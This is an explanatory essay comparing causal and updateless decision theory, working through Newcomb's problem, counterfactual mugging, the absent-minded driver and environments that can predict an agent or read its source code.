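# Is Any Decision Theory Still Optimal When the Environment Can Read the Agent's Source Code?

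## What are the two theories, and what can an environment know about an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and taking the option with the highest total. Decision theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given its current beliefs. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent picks the best policy, which is a full table of which action to take after each possible observation. It ranks policies by their expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it gave to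 possible worlds before it observed anything, and then takes the action that the best policy lists for its actual observation.

Whether CDT or UDT is better seems to depend on what the environment can find out about the agent. In a 2014 discussion of Soares's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter called one_forward asked for a case in which an agent that fully and correctly understands its situation would do better with CDT than with UDT. Another commenter, dankane, replied that the two agents are "identical and provably optimal" if the universe cannot read an agent's source code (*All of dankane's Comments + Replies*). If it can, dankane wrote, it is easy to construct scenarios that favour either one. For example, one scenario offers "Here have $1000 if you are a CDT agent", and another pays UDT agents instead.

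Nearly every word of that answer needs unpacking, starting with "identical".

### Actions, policies and programs

*Decision Theories* (orthonormal, 2012), a primer for newcomers, describes a decision theory as an algorithm that takes a description of the problem, including what the agent knows and wants, and outputs an action. A reader, jsteinhardt, objected that most decision theories do not specify how to carry out the computation, and that the computation they imply is usually infeasible (for chess, a search of the whole game tree). That seems right. The missing specification matters little when the question is what an agent with unlimited resources ought to compute, which is how Soares framed the aim of the field. It matters more when something in the environment inspects code, because many different programs could count as a "CDT agent", and the inspector has to recognise them.

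An action is one thing the agent does, such as pressing a button. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might face. Suppose an agent will see either a red or a green light and can then press or wait. It has two actions and four deterministic policies: always press, never press, press only on red, and press only on green. Each policy includes what the agent would do under the light that never comes on, and an environment that can predict the agent may respond to that. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines a policy more generally as a function from the history so far (past actions, observations and rewards) to a probability distribution over the next action.

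A program is the text of the algorithm that the agent runs, and different programs can have the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the example of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Their designs may differ, but if both work, both will return 7336 for 6288+1048. Similarly, suppose one agent's program builds a causal model of each problem it meets, works out expected utilities and prints the best action, while another's only looks up the first program's answers in a stored table. No test of behaviour can distinguish the two programs, but anyone who reads their source code can tell them apart.

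So dankane's claim that CDT and UDT agents are identical can only mean that they act alike. Their programs still differ, and the $1000 offers depend on that difference.

### How a CDT agent chooses

Soares sets out CDT on a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is some feature of the world and the arrows run from causes to effects. The procedure goes like this:

1. Find the node for the agent's own action, the list of available actions, and the node for the payoff.
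2. For each action in turn, overwrite the action node with a constant function that always returns that action.
3. Leave alone everything that the action does not cause, and calculate the expected payoff from current beliefs.
4. Take the action with the highest figure.

His first example is a fortune teller whose palm readings reliably match people's destinies. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, and the agent thinks them equally likely. A surgeon will give anyone a lucky palm for $10. With the action node set to "surgery", the agent ends up with $90 or $0, an average of $45. With it set to "no surgery", the agent gets $100 or $10, an average of $55, so the CDT agent declines the surgery. People with lucky palms do better in life, but the surgery doesn't change their destiny, and step 3 stops the agent from mistaking that correlation for an effect of the surgery.

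### How a UDT agent chooses

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) instead models the agent as a program S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X (all its memories and sense data), and must return an output Y. The world is a bigger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that calls S with X gets Y. So does any part that calls, with X, a different program S′ that always gives the same outputs as S. A choice therefore has consequences wherever the same function is computed, including places the agent's body cannot affect.

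Dai's first version chose an output for the one input at hand. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares that first version to a player who acts as if independent of what everyone else is deciding, when it could team up with its alternate selves. The repair, UDT1.1, optimises the whole policy in one go:

1. Start from the possible worlds, each with its prior probability and a utility for every way it might run.
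2. For each policy, work out how each world would run if the agent's program had that policy.
3. Weight the results by the prior and add them up.
4. Take the policy with the highest total, look up the entry for the actual observation, and do that.

Step 2 requires the agent to reason about what would follow if its own code returned something it may not actually return. How to do this is an unsolved problem, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that could do it.

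A UDT agent never discards the worlds that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrates the effect with counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A UDT agent that sees heads therefore pays, even though it knows it can no longer get the $10,000. A CDT agent that sees heads compares $0 with $100 and keeps its money.

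One reader of Soares's post took this to mean that UDT agents choose their own source code, which sounded incoherent. Soares replied that the agents choose only their strategy. Their code doesn't change, and running it produces the choice.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an older, related theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, kept the causal graphs and added uncertainty about correlated computations, representing the decision-maker as one such computation. The slogan in LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* is that agents should decide as if they determine the output of the abstract computation that they implement. TDT therefore treats a choice as fixing the output of every copy of the algorithm, much as UDT does. The two can still perform differently. In the comments, Soares pointed to a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle, on which he thought UDT succeeds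 and TDT fails.

### Two problems on which CDT and UDT disagree

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already left, after putting the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

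A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full, and nothing it does now can change the box's contents. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it takes both whatever p is. A UDT agent compares policies, and the predictor's forecast depends on the policy. Assume the predictor is 99% accurate for either policy. The policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The policy of taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the UDT agent takes one box.

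Soares calls his version of the prisoner's dilemma the token trade. A red player holds a green token and a green player holds a red one. Each can cash in a token of their own colour for $200 and one of the other colour for $100. The players are in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each decides whether to give their token to the other player.

| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
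| Agent gives | $200 for each | $0 for the agent, $300 for the other |
| Agent keeps | $300 for the agent, $0 for the other | $100 for each |

Let p now be the probability that the other player gives. Giving is worth $200p, and keeping is worth $300p + $100(1 − p) = $200p + $100. A CDT agent keeps its token because keeping is worth $100 more at any value of p. If the other player is a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the agent's policy, a UDT agent keeps its token for the same reason.

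Soares then makes the other player an exact copy of the agent. To avoid objections about the colours, he suggests a deterministic program that cannot tell red from green. The two choices must now match, so the players get either $200 each or $100 each. A UDT agent gives. A CDT agent still keeps, even though it knows it faces a copy, because step 2 of its procedure overwrites its own action node and leaves the copy's node unchanged, so each copy gets $100.

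### What an environment can respond to

The 2014 answer had two cases, a universe that can read source code and a universe that cannot. In a reply on dankane's page, one_forward raised a universe that does not fit neatly into either, because it cannot read the code but can simulate the agent. It therefore knows what the agent would choose without knowing which algorithm makes the choice. That is enough to pose Newcomb's problem, where CDT and UDT agents choose differently, so the question requires distinguishing three kinds of environment.

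In a non-reading environment, the state of the world depends on the agent's actions and on nothing else about the agent. The palm surgery is an example, because destiny there doesn't depend on who the agent is. This is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes this assumption before dropping it.

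A behaviour-reading environment can predict the agent's policy and responds to nothing else about the agent's program. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. The same 2026 paper credits Bell and colleagues (2021) with a formal version for reinforcement learning, in which rewards or the next state may depend directly on the policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an even simpler formulation, in which some parts of the world are "dependants" of the agent and each dependant's policy is a function F of the agent's policy. Because F takes only a policy as input, two agents with the same policy must get the same treatment. The paper acknowledges that its model therefore does not distinguish an exact copy of the agent from something that merely acts the same way in all relevant situations.

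An environment that reads source code can treat two agents differently even if their policies are the same. For example, an environment that gives $1000 only to CDT agents pays a program that reasons causally but not one that looks up the same answers in a table.

An environment's kind is determined by what its response depends on, not by how it gets its information. Newcomb's predictor may well study the agent's code. Yudkowsky and Soares let her use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a full computer simulation. The problem is still behaviour-reading as long as she fills the box according to the predicted choice, and not according to how the agent arrives at it.

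An environment meant to read only an agent's behaviour can easily end up reading its code by accident. One commenter under Soares's post objected that predicting any program from its source code would mean solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general). Another suggested an Omega that puts in the million only if it can quickly find a proof that the agent will take one box. The first commenter replied that an agent could then take one box and find it empty. This didn't trouble Soares, whose advice amounts to being easy to predict. But two programs might both take one box, the first by a short route and the second after a long simulation of Omega. They have the same policy, but only the first gets the million, so by the definition this Omega reads code. Any predictor with limited computing power will probably do some of this,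 so an environment that reads only behaviour is an idealisation, though a useful one.

### What "optimal" means

In a single environment that does not read the agent's source code, a policy is optimal, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* defines it, if it attains the highest possible value after every history. Such a policy always exists. Calling a decision theory optimal is a much stronger claim, because one algorithm has to handle many environments. An agent is optimal on a class of environments if it does at least as well as every other agent in every environment of the class.

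If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent has no clue which, some other agent will open the right door by luck. Nothing would ever qualify as optimal if "as well" referred to actual winnings. "As well" therefore has to mean expected utility, calculated with accurate probabilities, and the optimality proofs for both theories assume the agent has these probabilities.

Enlarging the class of environments can only make optimality harder to achieve. Suppose CDT is optimal on environments that can't read the agent's source code. If we add Newcomb's problem, CDT is no longer optimal, because an agent that takes one box expects $990,000, while the CDT agent expects $11,000. If we also add both $1000 offers, an optimal agent would have to collect both, which would require being a CDT agent and a UDT agent at once. We therefore can't say which theory is optimal without specifying the class.

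## Why are both theories optimal when the environment cannot read the agent?

In a non-reading environment, CDT and UDT recommend the same actions, and no other agent can expect to do better. The proof is short and consists mostly of regrouping a sum.

### The proof

Suppose the world is in some state s, the agent makes an observation o, and it then takes one action. P(s, o) is the probability that the state is s and the agent observes o. The utility of taking action a in state s is u(s, a), and π(o) is the action that policy π lists for observation o. Because the environment doesn't read the agent, P(s, o) is the same for every policy.

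1. For an observation o and an action a, multiply u(s, a) by P(s, o) for each state s and add up the results. Call the total V(o, a).
2. The expected utility of a policy π is V(o, π(o)), summed over all observations.
3. The term for o depends only on the policy's entry for o. The best policy therefore lists, for each observation, the action with the highest V(o, a). This is the policy that UDT picks.
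4. A CDT agent that has seen o gives each state the probability P(s, o)/P(o), and its action has no effect on the state. It therefore values action a at V(o, a)/P(o). Dividing by P(o) doesn't change which action comes out on top, so the CDT agent takes the action that UDT's policy lists.
5. Any other agent also has some policy, whatever its program looks like, and step 2 gives its expected utility too. None of its terms can exceed the maximum for that observation. Randomising doesn't help, since it only averages V(o, a) over several actions.

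So dankane was right that the two agents are identical, except in ties. If two actions have the same V(o, a), a CDT agent and a UDT agent may pick different ones, but neither does worse as a result.

In many problems, the agent makes several choices in a row, and an early action may change the state it faces later. The result still holds if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that at each choice it remembers everything it has observed and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the standard theorem that, with perfect recall, a plan is optimal if and only if the agent never reaches a point at which it would prefer a different plan for the rest of the problem.

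### A doctor with two test results

Suppose a doctor sees patients who have either a bacterial or a viral infection. A test comes back positive or negative, and the doctor then prescribes an antibiotic or waits. Out of every 100 patients:

| | Bacterial | Viral |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 30 | 10 |
| Negative test | 10 | 50 |

Prescribing is worth 10 if the infection is bacterial and 4 if it is viral. Waiting is worth 0 and 8 respectively.

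A UDT doctor compares four policies by their average value per patient and chooses to prescribe only after a positive test, which is worth 7.4. Always prescribing is worth 6.4, never prescribing 4.8, and prescribing only after a negative test 3.8.

A CDT doctor decides after seeing the result. After a positive test, the infection is bacterial with probability 30/40, so prescribing is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 2. After a negative test, the probability is 10/60, so prescribing is worth 5 and waiting is worth about 6.67. This doctor also prescribes only after a positive test and averages 7.4.

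Statisticians call a rule of this kind a treatment regime. One commenter on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* wrote that for the ordinary problems of causal inference "UDT just reduces to CDT", since it picks the optimal treatment regime. The commenter thought Newcomb's problem is different because Omega adds a causal path from the agent's decision algorithm to the outcome. The doctor's problem has no such path, since the patient has the infection regardless of how the doctor reasons.

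### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the environment doesn't read the agent, that the probabilities are correct, that payoffs depend only on the state and the action taken, and that the agent has perfect recall and enough computing power.

If the environment reads the agent, P(s, o) can change with the policy. Step 3 then fails because the policy's entry for one observation can affect the terms for other observations.

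If the probabilities are wrong, the two theories often do equally badly. A doctor who thinks the test is worthless will put the chance of a bacterial infection at 40% after either result, always prescribe, and average 6.4 under either CDT or UDT. But a mistake about whether the environment reads the agent can make their results differ. The only cases one_forward could think of where CDT does better involve this mistake. For example, an agent might believe it faces Newcomb's problem when Omega always puts money in both boxes. The UDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000.

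The payoff assumption rules out payoffs that depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the hospital is a behaviour reader that acts through the payoffs. Each morning it reads the doctor's protocol and deducts 2 points per patient if the protocol treats positive and negative tests differently. Prescribing only after a positive test is now worth 5.4 and always prescribing is worth 6.4, so a UDT doctor switches to always prescribing. A CDT doctor who sees a negative test reasons that the hospital has already either made the deduction or not, and so waits, averaging 5.4 across all patients.

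Computing power matters because the number of policies grows very quickly. With 20 yes-or-no symptoms, there are 2^20 possible observations (just over a million) and 2^(2^20) policies. A commenter on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* complained that UDT must settle its whole strategy before it can act. Another replied that it need only prove what the best strategy does in the present situation. In a non-reading environment, step 3 is such a proof, so a UDT doctor can ignore the other possible observations and compare two actions. But suppose the payoff depends on whether some enormous number is prime. An agent that can't work this out has to guess, and neither theory specifies what probability it should use, so agents that guess differently may act differently.

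### The absent-minded driver

Without perfect recall, CDT and UDT can recommend different actions even when nothing reads the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to take the second highway exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, the problem involves no Omega, and his two choices are correlated only because his memory is bad.

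His policy has a single entry, which applies at both exits. Always exiting gets him 0 and never exiting gets him 1, so he should randomise. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. UDT gives the same answer. Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* represents the trip as a world program that calls the driver's program at each exit with a random string, and UDT returns "exit" on a third of the possible strings.

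The puzzle starts when he reaches an exit. On the 2/3 plan he comes to the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so it seems he should think he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders p for the rest of the trip. Each p is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit and p + 4(1 − p) if he is at the second. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5, he values his plan at 1.6, but changing to p = 1/3 would be worth 1.8. He therefore wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

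A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so the figure of 3/5 no longer holds and he has to recalculate. The only value of p he would not revise is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar, less than the original plan.

The proof fails here because "I am at the second exit" is a state whose probability depends on the driver's policy. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that in Savage's classic theory of expected utility, states are independent of acts. What happens on the highway depends only on what the driver does, so the environment still cannot read him. With perfect recall, he would know what he had done at the first exit, and this problem would not arise.

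### Is the plan stable on the road?

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. Their main point is that a driver at one exit can choose only what he does there. At the other exit he will go through the same reasoning, and he knows this, but he can't make that choice from here. So he should hold the other choice fixed at 2/3 and compare his present options:

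- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, he will exit at the next one with probability 1/3, so continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The options tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A CDT agent would calculate the same way, since it overwrites one action node and leaves the other unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in any problem of the kind they model, an agent that treats its choices at other moments as given has no reason to depart from an optimal plan.

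I think this answers the puzzle as stated, but it doesn't restore the original theorem, because a stable policy isn't necessarily a good one.

In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a decision maker chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The best plan is R and then r. But L followed by l is also stable, because changing only one of the two choices doesn't help. A UDT agent compares whole policies and finds the better plan, while a CDT agent that expects itself to play l has no reason to switch from L to R.

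The reply also assumes that the driver can randomise. Suppose he can't. UDT's policy is to continue, for a payoff of 1. If a CDT driver expects to continue everywhere, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to exit everywhere, he must be at the first exit, so continuing is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0. Whichever policy he expects to follow, he prefers to do the opposite. In their survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein maintain that the paradox keeps its full force in this version, and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't have to assume a randomising device.

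Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that the driver must regard his other choice as out of reach. He will face identical circumstances later, so they question why he should believe that a change of mind is a one-off. They imagine that he runs a program to compute the rational strategy at each exit. He can accept its output, or erase the program and install one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on, so his present action does control what happens at the next exit. If the program returns a 2/3 probability of continuing and he believes he would have accepted it at any earlier exit, installing 1/3 looks better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 rather than 1.6. But if he always made that switch, he would face the choice only at the first exit, where switching is a mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein call several ways of reasoning about this case reasonable and decline to pick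 one, though they say in the original paper that committing to the plan made in the bar is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

The tie at 8/5 also depends on the figure of 3/5, which comes from counting visits to exits. Another rule starts from whole trips and splits the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches. On that rule, the driver is at the first exit with probability 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3, exiting is worth 4/3, and the plan is no longer stable. Schwarz (2008), however, argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for "thirders" and that "halfers" escape it. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which asks how someone who may wake once or twice, with no memory of the other waking, should assign probabilities. So when memory fails, it is disputed which probabilities are correct, although "correct probabilities" sounded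 like the most innocent of the assumptions.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often an agent returns to a state of mind it can't distinguish from an earlier one. A commenter on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* argued that any agent with finite memory has some chance of doing so, even if it is alone in the universe. That's true, but the chance is probably tiny for an agent with a clock and a notebook. It is larger for an organisation that must give the same simple instructions to many people in different positions, which is how Isbell interpreted imperfect recall in 1957. UDT can evaluate such instructions as a single policy, while under CDT each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given.

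## Which theory is optimal when the environment can predict behaviour but not see code?

When the environment can predict an agent's behaviour but not see its code, UDT is optimal as long as the agent has an accurate prior, and CDT is not. In Newcomb's problem, for example, UDT takes one box and CDT takes both.

### Where the equivalence proof breaks

The opaque box is either full or empty, and the agent sees the same thing in both cases. A policy therefore has only one entry: take one box, or take both. The equivalence proof assumed that each state has the same probability whatever the agent's policy is. With a 99% accurate predictor, however, the box is full with probability 0.99 if the policy is to take one box and 0.01 if the policy is to take both. Step 1 of the proof then no longer gives a single value for each action:

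| Agent's policy | Chance the box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent compares values within a row, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. A UDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000, because the action matches the policy only in those two cells. No agent gets the $991,000, because it would have to take both boxes while having a policy of taking one.

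The CDT agent needn't have any false beliefs. If it knows its own habits, it puts the chance of a full box at 1% and expects $11,000, which is what it gets on average. Given that belief, it has no reason to change its choice, even though the other policy is worth ninety times as much. Piccione and Rubinstein's forgetful decision maker could get stuck on a bad plan in the same way.

Taking one box is better even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If she is right with probability r whatever the agent's policy, taking one box is worth an average of $1,000,000r and taking both is worth an average of $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000. The first is larger when r exceeds 0.5005.

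It does matter that the forecast changes with the agent's own policy. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes Sobel's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist offers a passer-by $1,000 on a Monday. On the previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in the person's bank account if he predicted a refusal. He has tried this on two hundred people and made one mistake. He might base his predictions on a study of the person's childhood, or on a gene that predetermines the choice. But suppose the gene is merely common among people who refuse and doesn't determine the choice. Two agents with the same gene would then get the same deposit even if their policies differed. This psychologist would have an excellent record without reading policies, and a UDT agent that knew this would take the $1,000.

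Barnett thinks CDT is right about which things depend on which, but wrong to ignore predictors. His alternative, policy-based causal decision theory, uses causal reasoning to evaluate policies. If the policy causes the forecast, this reasoning favours the policy of refusing the $1,000. So one can accept UDT's answer here without giving up causal reasoning, provided one accepts that decision theory should evaluate policies.

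### Why no program does better than UDT

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out UDT1.1, the version that optimises the whole policy, as a formula. Let f be a policy and E a complete account of how all the possible worlds might run. U(E) is the utility of that account, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent's policy were f. The expected utility of f is then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E.

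The agent finds f*, the policy with the highest EU, and returns f*(X) on input X.

The optimality proof takes three steps:

1. Take any program. It does something in each situation it might face, so it has some policy f.
2. The environment responds only to the policy, so the program's expected utility is EU(f), whatever its source code looks like.
3. The UDT agent's policy is f*, and EU(f*) is at least as high as EU(f) because f* has the highest EU of all policies.

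CDT agents are among the programs in step 1. In the 2014 discussion, one_forward made the same point informally: a UDT agent can always make the choices a CDT agent would, and makes different ones only if they lead to a better result. dankane later accepted that UDT is provably optimal when it has correct priors and the universe reads an agent only by working out what it would do in hypothetical situations.

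Unlike the equivalence proof, this proof doesn't need perfect recall. The absent-minded driver lacks perfect recall but can still choose among policies, and UDT picks the best one.

The proof requires the agent to choose its whole policy at once. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that sees a coin land and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays the requested amount only if the two answers match. The best policy is to ask for $20 however the coin lands, and a UDT1.1 agent does so. But an agent running Dai's first version of UDT will say "$10" if it expects that it would say "$10" on the other side of the coin, since $10 is better than nothing.

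Step 3 also has a small gap, because a best policy may not exist. If there are finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them must have the highest EU. But suppose the agent can randomise, and a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent's probability p of taking one box is more than 1/2. Above 1/2, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p), which rises as p falls. At exactly 1/2, the box is empty and the expected payoff drops to $500. An agent can get as close as it likes to $1,000,500, but no policy reaches it. This problem doesn't arise if the predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that randomises.

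The proof may seem too easy because step 3 follows almost directly from the definition of UDT. The difficulty is in the conditions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe as "fairly trivial" a similar result for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The result is that AIXI gets the maximum expected reward if the environment really comes from AIXI's own prior.

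### What the proof requires

The payoff must depend only on the agent's policy. This rules out rewards for particular source code, but also ordinary rewards such as a prize for answering first. A program that searches through every policy will lose that prize to one that looks up the same answers in a table.

The agent also needs enough computing power to find the best policy, and it must correctly predict the results of each policy. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss game with Omega, the agent has to work out Omega's accuracy from its code. Suppose a policy of paying increases the probability that Omega predicts "will pay" by d. With a fair coin, the policy gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is worthwhile only if d is more than 1%. An agent that can't run Omega's code has to estimate d, which means assigning probabilities to the results of computations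 it hasn't done. According to LessWrong, much of the research on UDT concerns this kind of uncertainty.

In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes an agent's decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function can call the procedure several times to get its choices in different situations, so it can predict the agent's behaviour, but it can't read the source code. A problem is "calibrated", roughly, if the beliefs it gives the agent match what really happens.

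UDT provides an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem of the kind Demski prefers, but not a single procedure that is optimal for all of them. This is because the problem supplies only the agent's current beliefs, so the procedure itself must supply the prior. A CDT agent needs no prior beyond those current beliefs, which must include causal information.

So the theorem is weaker than "UDT is optimal" suggests. For each behaviour-reading environment, some UDT agent does at least as well as every other program, but no single UDT agent with a fixed prior does so in all of them. If the prior is part of the program, as it would be in a real machine, the theorem doesn't identify a program that is optimal on the whole class.

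### An offer that reverses Newcomb's problem

dankane tested the role of the prior with another offer: $1000 for anyone who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent has no choice to make when it gets this offer. It either has the right policy for Newcomb's problem or it doesn't.

Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem with probability q and this offer with probability 1 − q, and that the predictor is perfect. A policy of taking one box is worth $1,000,000q, since it earns nothing from the offer. A policy of taking both boxes earns $1,000 either way. Taking one box is therefore better if q exceeds 0.001. (If the predictor is 99% accurate in both cases, the threshold hardly changes.)

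If q is 0.0005, taking one box is worth $500 on average and taking both is worth $1,000, so a UDT agent takes both, even when it knows for certain that it is facing Newcomb's problem. What UDT recommends in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what else the agent might have faced. The usual answer, that the agent should take one box, is based on the assumption that nothing like the reversed offer was at all likely.

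The CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 whatever q is. The UDT agent never does worse than this on average if its estimate of q is accurate, but it can if the estimate is wrong. For example, if it believes that q is 0.01 when q is really 0.0001, it takes one box and averages $100, a tenth of what the CDT agent gets.

It is unclear how anyone would find the real value of q. dankane thought that both problems were so improbable that there was no meaningful way to estimate the ratio of their probabilities, and counted it in CDT's favour that a CDT agent can ignore possibilities it has already ruled out. Another commenter replied that CDT only hides the difficulty. A CDT agent decides as if the problem in front of it were the only one that could ever have come up.

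Both have a point. If an agent might really meet either predictor, the ratio affects how much money it should expect, and ignoring the ratio doesn't change that. But the optimality proof takes the right ratio as given, and UDT doesn't help the agent find it.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see anything that tells it how the predictor has acted. Counterfactual mugging adds an observation of this kind, and the best policy then requires the agent to do something that it knows will cost it money. As before, Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and on tails pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. The changes in the agent's wealth are:

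| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The entry for heads determines the payoff on tails, so the agent can't choose the best policy one observation at a time.

The optimality proof shows that paying has the highest expected value under the prior, but a UDT agent can still be worse off in some cases and may regret its policy. After heads, for example, the agent knows that it would have $100 more if it refused.

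Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, removes the obvious reasons for paying. The agent doesn't learn of the game until after the toss, so it can't sign a contract in advance that would fine it for refusing. It will never see Omega again. Even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so few other versions of the agent collect the $10,000. If Omega did keep coming back, the disagreement might disappear, because LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* suggests that even CDT would then recommend paying, to improve the chance of getting $10,000 in the next round.

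The structure can also arise without a supernatural predictor. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons, though he can't see her face.

Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing, and if she hides it, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. She can keep a high card secret only if she hides low ones too, and that policy loses her 25 cents on average.

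This problem also has a reversed version. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is better when $4,950(1 − p) exceeds $10,000p, which means when p is below about 0.33. (Another commenter calculated 9/29, or about 0.31, but this treats the $100 as a tenth of the prize when it is a hundredth.)

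Contrary to one reader's claim, No-mega matters just as much to a UDT agent after Omega has appeared as before. No-mega pays in worlds where Omega never appears, and the agent still weights those worlds by their prior probability.

### Should only present beliefs count?

Defenders of CDT think the agent should refuse, because the coin has landed and handing over $100 now can't change the result. The agent would be paying for a benefit in a world that it knows isn't real.

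Causal decision theorists can accept that paying is the better policy. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Coherent Care*, argues that a causal decision theorist can call defecting in a prisoner's dilemma the right act and still say that "the right sort of person to be" is one who cooperates. On this view, the UDT proof correctly ranks policies but doesn't establish which action is best for an agent that has just seen heads.

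Another argument for the defence is that acting on the prior seems to throw information away, since an agent's present beliefs include everything in its prior and everything it has learned since. It also isn't always clear what the prior should be. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from, and the story's only basis for them is Omega's statement that the coin was fair. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that treats the digit as unknown gives each case a probability of 1/2 and pays, but an agent whose prior already includes the digit knows that it is even and refuses. According to Demski, one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should include.

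UDT's supporters reply that a CDT agent disagrees with itself. If it heard about the game early enough, it would agree to pay. LessWrong adds a detail about timing. Suppose Omega predicts by making a copy of the agent. Before Omega makes the copy, a CDT agent will commit to paying, because the commitment affects what the copy does. Once the copy exists, the CDT agent refuses, even if it hasn't yet learned how the coin landed. Its expected gain from paying is $4,950 at both times, by any calculation that takes the copy's behaviour into account, and all that has changed is whether its choice causes that behaviour. (A CDT agent that can rewrite its own program could act on the earlier preference, if it gets the chance in time.)

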